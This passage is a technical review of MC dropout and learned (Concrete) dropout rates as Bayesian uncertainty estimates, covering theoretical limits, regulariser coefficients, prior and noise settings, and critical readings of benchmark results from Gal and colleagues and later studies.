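Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that dropout gives the true model a probability of zero. Their example is a weighted sum of ten bumps, with weights drawn from the prior and a noise standard deviation of 0.25. The exact posterior is a ten-dimensional Gaussian. Dropout replaces it with 2^10 = 1,024 point masses, one for each subset of the fitted weights that can be set to zero. None of these points matches the true weights, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

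The argument holds for any dropout rate, learned or fixed, as long as the masks are hard. Relaxed masks also allow weights between 0 and M, but never beyond M. In the one-weight model, M stays close to the posterior mean, so about half of the posterior mass still lies beyond M, where the learned distribution has none.

Predictions can be good even when the divergence is infinite. A thousand exact samples from the posterior would also give the true model a probability of zero, but the average of their predictions would be excellent. A more serious problem is that dropout places its points at M and at M's projections onto the axes and planes through the origin, whatever the shape of the posterior. In the example, the exact posterior has one mode, but the dropout distribution has 1,024. Le Folgoc and colleagues call these modes an artefact of the design. They also point out that the method can't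 represent a posterior that really has several modes, because the single vector M determines the position of every point.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout is better understood as a change to the model. In their reading, the on-or-off variables belong to a prior that favours zero weights, and MC dropout samples them from that prior without updating their probabilities from the data. This criticism applies fully only to a hand-chosen rate. Concrete dropout fits the probability to the data, but it uses one probability for a whole layer, whereas they would fit one for each variable. Learning the rate changes the probability of each weight setting that dropout can produce, but those settings still form the same pattern.

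### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A common defence of dropout is that many weight settings give the same function, and users need only the predictions to be right. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) accept this standard in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* and judge dropout by the mean and variance of its predictions. They ask whether the family of dropout distributions contains a good approximation, and whether training finds it.

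For shallow networks, the answer to the first question can be no. Their theorem concerns a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs. The output variance is then a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between two inputs it can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however far apart they are.

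The proof is short. The first layer has no randomness, so each hidden unit's activation a_i(x) is a fixed linear function of the input. The masks on the hidden units are independent, and the variances of their contributions add up:

Var f(x) = Σ Var(w_i) · ReLU(a_i(x))² + Var(b)

Here w_i is the random output weight of unit i, and b is the output offset. Each squared ReLU is convex because it is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other, and a sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex. Correlations between the output weights could add negative terms and make the sum non-convex, but independent masks rule out such correlations.

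The general version of the theorem covers any independent output weights with finite variance, so it applies to learned dropout rates and relaxed masks as well as fixed rates. It holds regardless of the prior, regulariser or optimiser, and also applies to other non-linearities whose square is convex.

Applying dropout to the inputs as well removes the convexity but brings other limits. In a network with one hidden layer whose biases are fixed, the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance at any set of points that surrounds it. The origin matters because data are usually centered on it by subtracting their mean.

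Another limit applies at any depth if the network has a single input and hard masks. With probability p, dropout removes the input, and the network then gives the same output for every input value. If the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, their mean predictions can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.1, this is 0.89, so the network can't confidently predict two very different values. The limit rises to 8.9 at p = 0.001. This favors a lower learned rate at the input, and Gal and colleagues found that the input layer's rate dropped to essentially zero on every dataset in their standard regression benchmark.

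Two hidden layers are enough to remove the limit on the mean and variance. Foong and colleagues proved that, if the inputs are not dropped, such a network can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance on a bounded, closed region. This holds for every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1 if the layers are wide enough. The proof uses the copies and cancelling pairs of units described above. It doesn't cover other properties of the predictions, such as the correlation between outputs at different inputs, or show that training will find the right weights.

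### Testing the predictions

To test the predictions, Foong and colleagues used two references close to exact inference. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior itself. The other was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. On two clusters of points in two dimensions, the references agreed closely and gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. A dropout network with one hidden layer of 50 units gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at the data.

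The same problem appeared in deeper networks, where the theorem doesn't apply. In networks with one to ten hidden layers, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters of data and somewhat too large at the clusters. A prior with a smaller variance reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but made the standard deviation at the clusters even larger relative to the reference. Similar errors appeared with random clusters in five dimensions.

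The result comes from the dropout objective, not from a poor starting point for training. Foong and colleagues first fitted a network with two hidden layers directly to the reference mean and variance. This gave it the right uncertainty between the clusters, so the family does contain a suitable distribution. When they gradually replaced the reference target with the usual dropout objective, the extra uncertainty disappeared.

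They also tested whether the errors matter for a practical task. In active learning, a model chooses which examples to label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. The data came from a simulated naval propulsion system, with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, chosen by uncertainty or at random. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

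| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, by uncertainty | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, by uncertainty | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Active learning cut the error by about a factor of three with exact inference, but with dropout it tripled the error in the shallow network and made little difference in the deeper ones. The shallow network's uncertainty stayed high in clusters that were already heavily sampled, so active learning kept choosing examples from them and missed other clusters. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because active learning was known to fail on it, so the result shows that dropout's errors can seriously harm active learning but doesn't show how often they do.

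The defence is stronger when observation noise dominates. In the one-weight model with z = 2, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for the exact posterior and 1 for the noise, and x = 1. The total variance is then 1.010 with exact inference and 1.004 with dropout, so the prediction intervals are almost identical. The error matters when a decision depends on the epistemic variance alone, as in active learning and exploration. Dropout's uncertainty can also be useful without resembling the exact posterior. Foong and colleagues leave open how much of dropout's practical success depends on that resemblance.

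All of these dropout experiments used a fixed rate of 0.05, so they do not test Concrete dropout. A learned rate could correct the overall spread, and it might help at the heavily sampled clusters, since the rate can fall as data arrive. But in a network with one hidden layer, changing the rate with the weights fixed multiplies the variance by the same factor at every input. A higher rate would therefore widen the spread both between the clusters, where it is too small, and at the data, where it is already too large. In deeper networks, separate rates and retrained weights could also change the pattern of the spread, but the experiment that started from the right uncertainty suggests that the objective may not favour the correct pattern.

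## How do the prior, the noise level and the amount of data set the uncertainty?

Concrete dropout learns the dropout rates, but the user still chooses the settings that determine them. The prior length-scale l sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero, and the noise precision τ sets how much each error counts. The number of training examples N sets how much the data count relative to the prior.

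### The two regularisers

The published code takes two coefficients: a weight regulariser, which multiplies the penalty on the weights, and a dropout regulariser, which multiplies the entropy term. For the mean squared error (MSE) they are l²/(τN) and 2/(τN), because turning the objective's likelihood term into the MSE requires multiplying the whole objective by 2/τ. For a classifier, the average cross-entropy is already the average negative log likelihood and contains no τ, so the KL term divided by N is added without rescaling. The same holds in regression if training also learns τ, because the loss must then be the full Gaussian negative log likelihood. In the table, f is the network's output.

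| Loss that the program minimises | Weight regulariser | Dropout regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, fixed τ | l²/(τN) | 2/(τN) |
| Average cross-entropy | l²/(2N) | 1/N |
| Average of τ(y − f)²/2 − (log τ)/2, learned τ | l²/(2N) | 1/N |

The code's documentation is ambiguous about cross-entropy. Gal and colleagues tell users to ignore "the factor of two", but only the formula for the dropout regulariser contains a visible 2. A reader who changes that formula to 1/N and leaves the weight regulariser at l²/N penalises the weights twice as much as intended, which is the same as multiplying l by √2. Wojcik (2023) writes out the whole loss for a classifier in *BFBrain*, a program that tests whether the energy of a proposed physical theory has a lowest value, and gets l²/(2N) for the weights and 1/N for dropout. Readers can check their own coefficients by dividing the first by the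 second, which gives l²/2 in every row of the table.

If the loss averages over several outputs, the user must also divide both coefficients by the number of outputs, because the likelihood sums over them. A network that labels every pixel of N images of size H × W has N · H · W labels, so the coefficients should be divided by that number. Gal and colleagues give the dropout regulariser for their street-scene network as 0.01 × N × H × W. As a coefficient in a per-pixel average, this would be 100 for a single image of 100 × 100 pixels. A coefficient that large would hold every dropout rate near 0.5, but they report that several layers became largely deterministic. The printed formula is probably a mistake or follows another convention.

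In a regression with τ = 1, N = 1,000 and a layer with K = 512 inputs, the dropout regulariser is 0.002, so at p = 0.5 the entropy term is 0.002 × 512 × 0.693 = 0.71. If the targets have a variance of 1, a network that always predicts their average has an MSE of 1, and learning can reduce the MSE by at most 1. The entropy term of this single layer is about 70% of that maximum reduction. With N = 100,000, the entropy term is only 0.007.

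Raising τ to 100 while N stays at 1,000 has the same effect, because both regularisers depend on the product τN. Assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 therefore weakens the prior as much as using a hundred times as much data.

The weight term is tiny in this example, about 0.0001 if the layer also has 512 outputs and its stored weights have a variance of 1/512, a common starting value.

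In regression, the code's default coefficients, 10⁻⁶ for the weights and 10⁻⁵ for dropout, correspond to τN = 200,000 and l = 0.45. If a user keeps these defaults with 1,000 examples and τ = 1, the entropy term is 200 times too weak, and the dropout rates will fall lower than they would with the correct coefficient.

### A higher rate with less uncertainty

The length-scale l affects the dropout rate only through the weights, because it does not appear in the entropy term. A larger l shrinks the weights, so dropping them does less harm and the rate rises. But dropping a smaller weight also changes the output less.

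The one-weight model from the previous section shows which effect wins. Its learned rate is 1/(1 + exp(z²/2)), where z is the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation. Suppose that Σx² = 10, Σxy = 5 and τ = 1:

| l² | Learned rate p | Weight when kept | Learned variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.038 | 0.091 |
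| 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |

Raising l² from 0.01 to 10 raises the learned dropout rate from 0.22 to 0.35 but cuts the variance of the weight from 0.043 to 0.014. The learned rate is therefore not a measure of uncertainty, and using it to compare networks with different priors can rank their uncertainty in the wrong order.

Gal's thesis chapter *Deep Insights* reports the same trend for deep networks. A short length-scale produces more erratic functions and more uncertainty, while a long one produces heavily regularised networks that may fit the data less well. Gal also notes that the spread depended strongly on the length-scale and the non-linearity, and less on whether the noise came from on-or-off masks or Gaussian multipliers.

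### Choosing the length-scale

In their regression and digit experiments, Gal and colleagues gave each layer its own length-scale, l · √K, where K is the layer's number of inputs and l is a constant for the whole network. This makes the prior variance of each weight 1/(l²K). A unit that sums K weighted inputs of typical size 1 then has a prior standard deviation of 1/l, whereas without the scaling it would grow with K.

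They chose the constant separately for each regression dataset, based on performance on validation data. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they tried 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 2, and 0.01 gave the best balance between likelihood and accuracy.

This value is better understood as a setting that controls the strength of the weight penalty than as a belief about the weights. In a layer with 512 inputs, it gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 4.4, a hundred times that of commonly used starting weights. In a network with three such hidden layers, weights drawn from this prior would turn ordinary inputs into outputs in the tens of millions, so the network would predict nearly every label with certainty before seeing any data.

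Wojcik used an unscaled l of 0.1 for hidden layers of 128 units and found that somewhat larger or smaller values made little difference. This is close to the prior that Gal and colleagues chose for MNIST, which gives 0.01 × √128 = 0.11 for layers of that size. Because the two classification problems are quite different, this agreement makes 0.01 a reasonable starting point for a search, though a search is still needed.

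Choosing the length-scale on validation data seems to give up an advantage of Bayesian methods. In exact inference, one can choose it without validation data by maximising the evidence p(D), which falls when the prior is too wide or too narrow. The Concrete dropout objective can't replace the evidence here because, as Hron and colleagues point out, it isn't a bound on it. Tuning the prior with this objective can therefore favour settings where dropout happens to approximate the posterior well.

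The failure can go in either direction. The usual objective omits the normalizing constant of the Gaussian prior, which contributes log l per weight and does not affect M or p. Comparing values of l requires deciding whether to include it. For the one-weight model, the table gives the exact log evidence and the dropout objective with and without the prior's constant, all omitting terms that do not depend on l. Higher values are better.

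| l² | Exact log evidence | Dropout objective with log l | Dropout objective without log l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.21 | −0.80 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 3.05 | 0.75 |

The exact evidence peaks at l² = 6.7. The dropout objective keeps rising as l grows if it includes the log l term, and is highest at l = 0 if it doesn't. The published loss omits this term, so making l trainable would drive l to zero and remove the weight penalty.

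*Deep Insights* describes the first failure in the version of the objective that replaces each point with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Once the weights have shrunk to zero, the bound rises by log l for each weight until l approaches 1/σ. With σ at 10⁻³³, this raises the bound by about 75 million for a network with a million weights. Fitting 100,000 standardised targets perfectly with τ = 1 would raise it by at most 50,000. The network with the highest bound therefore ignores its inputs and predicts the average of the data.

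On MNIST, however, Gal and colleagues found that the ELBO was a good indicator of which length-scale gave the best predictive log likelihood. They did not see this for other settings. The test covered one dataset and six widely spaced length-scales, so it shows that the ELBO can rank length-scales correctly over a limited range, but it does not show that optimising the length-scale without limits is safe.

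### Choosing or learning the noise precision

The noise precision τ strongly affects the learned rate. In the one-weight model with l² = 0.01, assuming a noise standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 raises p from 0.22 to 0.42 and the learned variance from 0.043 to 0.061. Assuming 0.5 lowers them to 0.007 and 0.0017. The rate and the variance move together in this model because τ hardly changes the size of the weight.

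Training can learn τ along with everything else. If all examples share one τ, its best value for given weights and rates satisfies

1/τ = average of (y − f)² over examples and masks

This average is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance that the masks add. In exact Bayesian inference, fitting the training data makes the squared error smaller than the true noise variance, and the posterior variance roughly makes up the difference. In a dropout network whose spread is too large, the two terms don't offset each other this way, and part of the epistemic variance is included twice, once in the spread of the predictions and once in 1/τ.

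Gal and colleagues learned τ for their regression benchmark with variational expectation-maximisation. They alternated between improving the weights and dropout rates with τ fixed and improving τ with the weights and rates fixed. They put a Gamma(0.1, 0.01) prior on τ for every dataset. Training was very slow, so they ran each step for only a fixed number of iterations.

Training had to start with a low τ, meaning a high assumed noise, because it otherwise collapsed into poor local optima. The paper does not explain why, but the size of the terms suggests a cause. At τ = 100, every error counts a hundred times as much as at τ = 1, including those the dropout masks cause. The dropout rates may then fall close to zero before the network has learned to spread its signal over many units, and a rate near zero recovers slowly. A network with almost no dropout can also fit the noise in the training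 data, which keeps the average error small and τ high.

If τ started low, however, it could still be too low when training stopped. Gal and colleagues therefore ran the last update of τ until it converged, and the results were similar to those in Gal and Ghahramani's earlier work. On one dataset, about the energy efficiency of buildings, this raised the test log likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84 without changing the prediction error. They suggest a more careful prior on τ, a better starting value, or Bayesian optimisation of τ as possible remedies.

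Comparing the ELBO across fixed values of τ is not a reliable way to choose τ. In Gal's tests with fixed dropout rates in *Deep Insights*, the ELBO at p = 0.5 was only slightly higher for τ = 10 than for 20 or 50, although the test likelihood was much better at 10 than at 50. Each τ defines a different model with its own evidence, so a difference between two ELBOs may reflect only how loose each bound is.

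### One copy of the data or many?

A sound measure of epistemic uncertainty must shrink as data accumulate. Dropout with a fixed rate and regulariser does not meet this requirement because, as Osband and colleagues proved, it gives the same uncertainty for one copy of a dataset as for many. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus the regulariser, and copying every example changes neither term. Their lemma holds for any loss and network architecture. They call it somewhat contrived, since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but it shows that nothing in the objective depends on the amount of data.

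They also show that stronger weight decay does not help in a linear network that adds up its weights, like the one Verdoja and Kyrki analysed, because it shrinks the mean prediction and the spread by the same factor.

A fixed dropout rate can seriously harm decisions. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. Each round, it picks the machine with the higher estimated value in a single random pass. If d units contribute to each machine's estimate and the dropout rate is p, all the units for the better machine are dropped with probability p^d, and the agent then picks the worse machine at least half the time. With ten units and p = 0.5, this alone causes a wrong choice about once in 2,000 rounds, however long the agent has played. Its total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while a better approximation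 to the posterior would make it grow only logarithmically. Osband and colleagues stress that the bound is very conservative.

The lemma does not apply to concrete dropout because concrete dropout divides the KL term by N. Duplicating the dataset leaves the average loss unchanged but halves the weight of the KL term, so the optimum moves. In the one-weight model with l² = 0.01, the learned dropout rate is 0.22 with one copy of the data, 0.08 with two and 0.007 with four. The learned variance falls from 0.043 to 0.018 to 0.0017, while the exact variance falls from 0.100 to 0.050 to 0.025.

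Dividing only the weight decay by N would not be enough. The weights would then change slightly with the amount of data, but the masks would remain as noisy as before. Avoiding the lemma also depends on the user updating the coefficients. If both regularisers stay constant as data accumulate, the lemma applies again even though the rates are trainable, because copying the data changes no part of the loss.

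Osband and colleagues remark that learned dropout rates improve the approximation as data accumulate. Here that holds only in absolute terms, because the learned variance is already 15 times too small after four copies.

Such a rapid fall can also harm decisions by making an agent stop exploring too soon. Suppose the agent with two machines has one weight for each, with its own learned rate and on-or-off masks. It tries the machine that looks worse only when a mask drops the other machine's weight. The chance of this falls exponentially as the agent plays that other machine, so on average it makes only a limited number of such trials. If the better machine pays badly in the first few rounds, the agent may never return to it, whereas with a fixed rate it would keep exploring forever.

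Osband and colleagues raise a further objection that applies at any dropout rate. Many agents estimate the long-term value of a situation from the estimated value of the situation that follows it. Suppose that the later value has mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², and that the agent fits an independent distribution with mean μ and variance σ² by minimising the expected squared difference. That expectation is

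(μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

and its minimum is at σ = 0. The agent is then certain about the first value even though it depends entirely on an uncertain one. The fault lies in the loss, so better dropout rates cannot correct it.

### What happens to learned rates as data accumulate?

To test the effect of dataset size, Gal and colleagues generated between 10 and 10,000 points from y = 2x + 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units three times for each dataset size. The network learned its dropout rates and predicted a noise precision for each point. As the amount of data increased, the estimated noise approached the true value of 1 and the epistemic uncertainty fell.

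The epistemic uncertainty fell slowly, however. Gal and colleagues' conference poster plots the epistemic standard deviation on an axis that runs only from 0.80 down to 0.45. For an exact Bayesian fit of a straight line with a weak prior, the typical value is about √(2/N), which is 0.45 with 10 points and 0.014 with 10,000. A neural network is more flexible than a line, but even a model with 20 effective parameters would reach about 0.045 with 10,000 points. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty falls with more data, as expected, but remains much too high when there are many data points.

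Even with 10,000 points, the dropout rates were still between 0.2 and 0.4. Gal and colleagues' digit experiments suggest an explanation: a network becomes confident only after it has seen many examples relative to its size. A simplified layer shows why size matters so much. Suppose that K inputs contribute equally to an output of size a, and that the weights adjust to keep the average output constant. The masks then add a variance of (a²/K) · p/(1 − p). Setting the resulting slope of the likelihood term equal to that of the entropy term, and ignoring the weight term, gives

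(1 − p)² · log((1 − p)/p) = N τ a² / (2K²)

Width enters twice. A wider layer has a stronger entropy term, and it also averages out more of the noise, so the likelihood objects less to each dropped unit. The rate therefore depends on N/K², and doubling the width requires four times as much data for the same rate. With a = 8, the height of the line at x = 0, τ = 1 and K = 1,024, the formula gives these rates:

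| N | Rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The value for 10,000 points lies within the observed range, though the match is partly luck. If the output offset supplies the constant 8 and the units represent only the slope, the formula gives 0.48 for typical inputs of size 1. Under either assumption, 10,000 examples are few for a layer this wide, even when the function is a straight line.

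*Deep Insights* reports an earlier run with the same function, noise and layer sizes, but somewhat different results. The first layer's rate was near zero for every amount of data, and the other layers' rates were between 0.1 and 0.2 with 10,000 points. The plot in the thesis shows four layers and the one on the poster shows three, so the later run may not have applied dropout to the single input x. In theory, the dropout rate for x should be near zero, because dropping the only input leaves the network nothing to predict from, and the entropy term is very weak for a layer with K = 1.

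Lower dropout rates can also accompany higher epistemic uncertainty. The earlier run had the lower rates, but its epistemic standard deviation is plotted on an axis from 0.6 to 1.1, above most of the later run's range.

### Layers, width and digits

Gal and colleagues next varied the amount of data and the width of the network on MNIST, using up to 50,000 training images. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, the dropout rates of the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those of the third hidden layer and the output layer changed relatively little. The ratio N/K² for the full training set is about 20 times as large as in the largest synthetic experiment, which fits the lower rates in the early layers.

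The likelihood must account for much of the difference between the layers, because the second and third hidden layers have the same shape and prior length-scale, so their weight and entropy terms have the same form and coefficients. Noise in an early layer can disturb the features that all later layers depend on. The pattern matches the common practice of using little dropout in the first layers and more in the later ones, and Gal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence for the variational interpretation of dropout.

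"Concrete dropout" advises against removing dropout from the first layer in advance, since its rate goes to zero only when the data are informative enough. In Wojcik's physics classifier, however, dropout on the inputs somewhat reduced accuracy and made the uncertainty less useful, so the final version fixes the input rate at zero and keeps the corresponding weight penalty. Wojcik's explanation is that each input is a coefficient of the theory, and no network can give a reliable answer without all of them. When the user knows that every input is essential, fixing the rate at zero gives the network information that it would otherwise need many examples to learn.

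When Gal and colleagues compared networks of different widths, the first layer's dropout rate stayed close to zero, but the other layers' rates rose steadily with width. They attribute this rise to greater epistemic uncertainty in larger models. Results from the simplified layer are a reason to be cautious about that explanation. With 10,000 examples and a = 8, widening the layer from 1,024 to 4,096 inputs raises its dropout rate from 0.33 to 0.48 but lowers its output variance from 0.031 to 0.015. Much of the rise in the rate may come from the factor K in the entropy term.

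### An agent that collects its own data

Learning the rate is most useful when the dataset grows during training. Wojcik's classifier, for example, repeatedly chooses new examples to label. Gal and colleagues tested a similar situation in reinforcement learning, where an agent pushes a cart to try to balance a pendulum hanging from it. The agent plans its pushes using a network that predicts how the cart and pendulum will move.

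An earlier version of this agent by Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen used a fixed dropout rate of 0.1, chosen by a grid search that balanced exploration against reward over several episodes. With Concrete dropout, the rates fell as the agent collected more episodes, and so did the epistemic uncertainty about all four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pendulum's angle and angular speed). The objection about propagating uncertainty between value estimates does not apply directly to this network, because it predicts movements and not long-term values.

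The agent matched the earlier version's cumulative reward of 16.5 over 25 time steps. The benefit in this task was avoiding the search for a dropout rate or the design of a schedule for lowering it. The fall in uncertainty is harder to interpret than in the synthetic experiment, because Gal and colleagues measured it on validation data split off from everything the agent had collected so far. As the agent improves, it may repeat similar movements, so later validation sets can contain more situations that the training data already covers well. Some of the decline could therefore come from easier test cases, and a fixed validation set would have separated this effect from the rest of the decline.

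## Do learned rates beat rates chosen by hand?

In most of the 2017 experiments by Gal and colleagues, learned dropout rates performed about as well as hand-tuned ones, and learning them during training avoided a separate search. For example, the pendulum agent earned the same reward with learned rates as with a fixed rate from a grid search.

### Nine regression datasets

Gal and colleagues tested regression on nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare methods. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and each prediction averaged 10,000 random passes. The baseline was a two-layer network with standard dropout. The table gives the average log likelihood of the test data (higher is better) and the root mean squared error (lower is better). The figures for learned rates were measured after the final update of the noise precision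 τ, described in the previous section.

| Dataset | Examples | Log likelihood, fixed | Log likelihood, learned | Error, fixed | Error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 4.32 | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | −1.48 | −0.84 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | −1.37 | −0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 8,192 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
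| Boston house prices | 506 | −2.34 | −2.35 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| Red wine quality | 1,588 | −0.90 | −0.94 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Power plant output | 9,568 | −2.67 | −2.75 | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.70 | −2.81 | 3.62 | 3.85 |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | −2.82 | −3.12 | 4.50 | 4.46 |

Learned rates gave a higher log likelihood on four datasets and a lower one on five, although the difference on the Boston data was well within the standard error. The gains were larger than the losses, so the average difference was 0.27 in favour of learned rates, but the median difference was −0.01.

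The paper summarises the results by average rank among four columns, where lower is better. A deep Gaussian process, a different kind of model, comes first with 1.44. Learned rates average 2.44 after the final noise update and 3.56 before it, and fixed dropout averages 2.56. The updated learned rates' lead of 0.12 over fixed dropout depends on the other two columns being in the ranking. When only these two methods are ranked, fixed dropout leads by 1.44 to 1.56.

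The ranking also handles ties badly. The noise update doesn't change the predictions, so the two learned-rate columns have identical errors on every dataset, yet their average ranks for error are 2.00 and 3.00. Since tied results can differ by 1.00 in average rank, a difference of 0.12 isn't meaningful.

Some of the gains may come from the noise precision τ and not from the dropout rates. On the energy data, the two networks had nearly the same error, so the gap in log likelihood must come from their predicted uncertainty. A Gaussian whose standard deviation equals the fixed-rate network's test error of 0.47 would score about −0.66, which is far better than that network's −1.48 and better than the −0.84 with learned rates. The fixed-rate network's uncertainty was badly scaled, and a better τ might have closed the gap without changing the dropout rate. The same calculation counts against the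 learned rates on the concrete-strength data, where it gives −2.91 and the network scored −3.12.

A conference reviewer of the paper asked why concrete dropout had a worse log likelihood than standard dropout in most of the cases shown, when it is meant to improve uncertainty. Two reviewers also asked how the baseline's dropout rate had been set. The published paper calls the baseline hand-tuned but doesn't give the rates used on these datasets.

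### Digits and street scenes

On MNIST, Concrete dropout reached an accuracy of 98.6%, the same as hand-tuned dropout. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.12 percentage points, so the test couldn't have detected a difference of 0.1 points. The same reviewer objected that the experiment did not evaluate the uncertainty and did not show whether training had found the same rates as the manual search.

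The largest network in the 2017 paper was a DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Gal and colleagues trained it to label every pixel of the CamVid street scenes. They kept the original training scheme, whose designers had set the dropout rate to 0.2 by hand. The overlap figures (mean intersection over union) are percentages. The calibration errors come from Gal and colleagues' conference poster and measure the gap between predicted probabilities and the frequency of correct labels.

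| Network | Overlap without MC dropout | Overlap with MC dropout | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 65.8 | – | 0.0401 |
| Fixed rate of 0.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 0.0316 |
| Learned rates | 67.2 | 67.4 | 0.0296 |

Adding dropout at a fixed rate improved the overlap by 1.3 to 1.4 points, and learning the rates added another 0.1 to 0.2. The paper reports no error ranges or repeated runs for this table, and two runs of the same network could easily differ by 0.2 points.

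Calibration follows the same pattern. About four fifths of the total improvement came from using dropout at all, and one fifth from learning the rates. The poster labels the calibration errors as mean squared errors, but the paper calls them root mean squared errors. Learning the rates reduced the typical gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 17.8 to 17.2 percentage points if the poster is right, or from 3.2 to 3.0 if the paper is right. Either way, it removed only a small part of the miscalibration, as the reviewer also pointed out.

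Gal and colleagues tried starting rates between 0.05 and 0.5, and in each layer they plotted, the learned rates converged to similar values within 40,000 training steps. This is reassuring, because a bad start could have trapped gradient descent in a poor local optimum. The agreement doesn't show that these rates are the best ones for held-out data, since every run minimised the same objective.

Concrete dropout learned a different pattern across layers from the one earlier researchers had found by hand. A grid search on Bayesian SegNet, another network for labelling street scenes, had favoured dropout in the middle layers, which hold the most parameters. Concrete dropout gave the second and last layers higher rates, and the paper describes the first and middle layers as largely deterministic, though the reviewer read the plot as showing a rate of about 0.2 in the middle layer. The best pattern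 may differ between the two networks because their structures differ. Nobody trained the DenseNet with the hand-tuned pattern to see which worked better.

Anyone repeating the experiment also has to decide which coefficient to use for the dropout regulariser. The conference version by Gal and colleagues repeats the preprint's doubtful expression, which multiplies by N where the general formula divides by N. The released layer code takes the coefficient as an input, so it doesn't show which value they used for CamVid.

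### What learning the rates saves

These results are stronger evidence that learning dropout rates saves time than that it improves performance. Gal and colleagues estimate that it can save weeks of training for a large vision model. They also conclude that learned rates give performance "comparable" to the best fixed rate, which is a fair summary of the tables.

Concrete dropout saves less tuning than the number of dropout rates suggests, because the user must still tune the prior length-scale. With fixed dropout, a careful user would search over both weight decay and the rate, as *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) did on a two-dimensional grid. Concrete dropout reduces such a search to one dimension if all layers share a rate, and saves far more tuning if each layer has its own.

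A second reviewer asked for a comparison with Bayesian optimisation, which is a stronger baseline than grid search, but the published paper does not include one.

### Comparisons since 2017

Most later studies that use Concrete dropout don't compare it with a fixed-rate network. Two studies from 2026, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* and *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, instead compare it with other kinds of uncertainty estimate. Both use an entropy term without the factor K, so their objective differs slightly from the one Gal and colleagues derived.

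The crash study does report what happened to its 25 learned rates. All of them started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest were in the layers that feed information about the car part's geometry into the rest of the network, and the study concludes that this pathway carries the greatest uncertainty. The training settings suggest a more cautious reading:

1. With 85 simulations in batches of two, 200 epochs amount to about 8,600 training steps.
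2. The learning rate fell from 0.0001 to zero along a cosine curve, so it averaged 0.00005.
3. The optimiser, AdamW, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in one step. If the log odds of p had the same learning rate as the weights, they could move by about 0.43 in total.
4. From a start of 0.10, that allows final rates between about 0.067 and 0.146.

The highest learned rate, 0.143, is almost at this limit. Some rates were probably still rising when the learning rate became too small to move them further. By epoch 150, when the study reports that the rates had stabilised, only 2.5% of the possible movement was left. The direction each rate moved is informative, but the final values depend heavily on the hand-chosen starting value.

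Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, compared five models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. The network with Concrete dropout achieved the highest reward in five of six simulated control tasks, but this doesn't show that learned rates were the cause, because none of the other models used dropout at a fixed rate. The Concrete dropout network was also the only neural network that learned the noise level, and it was larger. In the pendulum task, it had two layers of 100 units, while the plain network had two layers of 32. The agent also trained on only its latest 2,000 observations. In the two tasks with 500 steps per episode, the dataset therefore stopped growing after about four episodes, leaving much less reason to adapt the rate.

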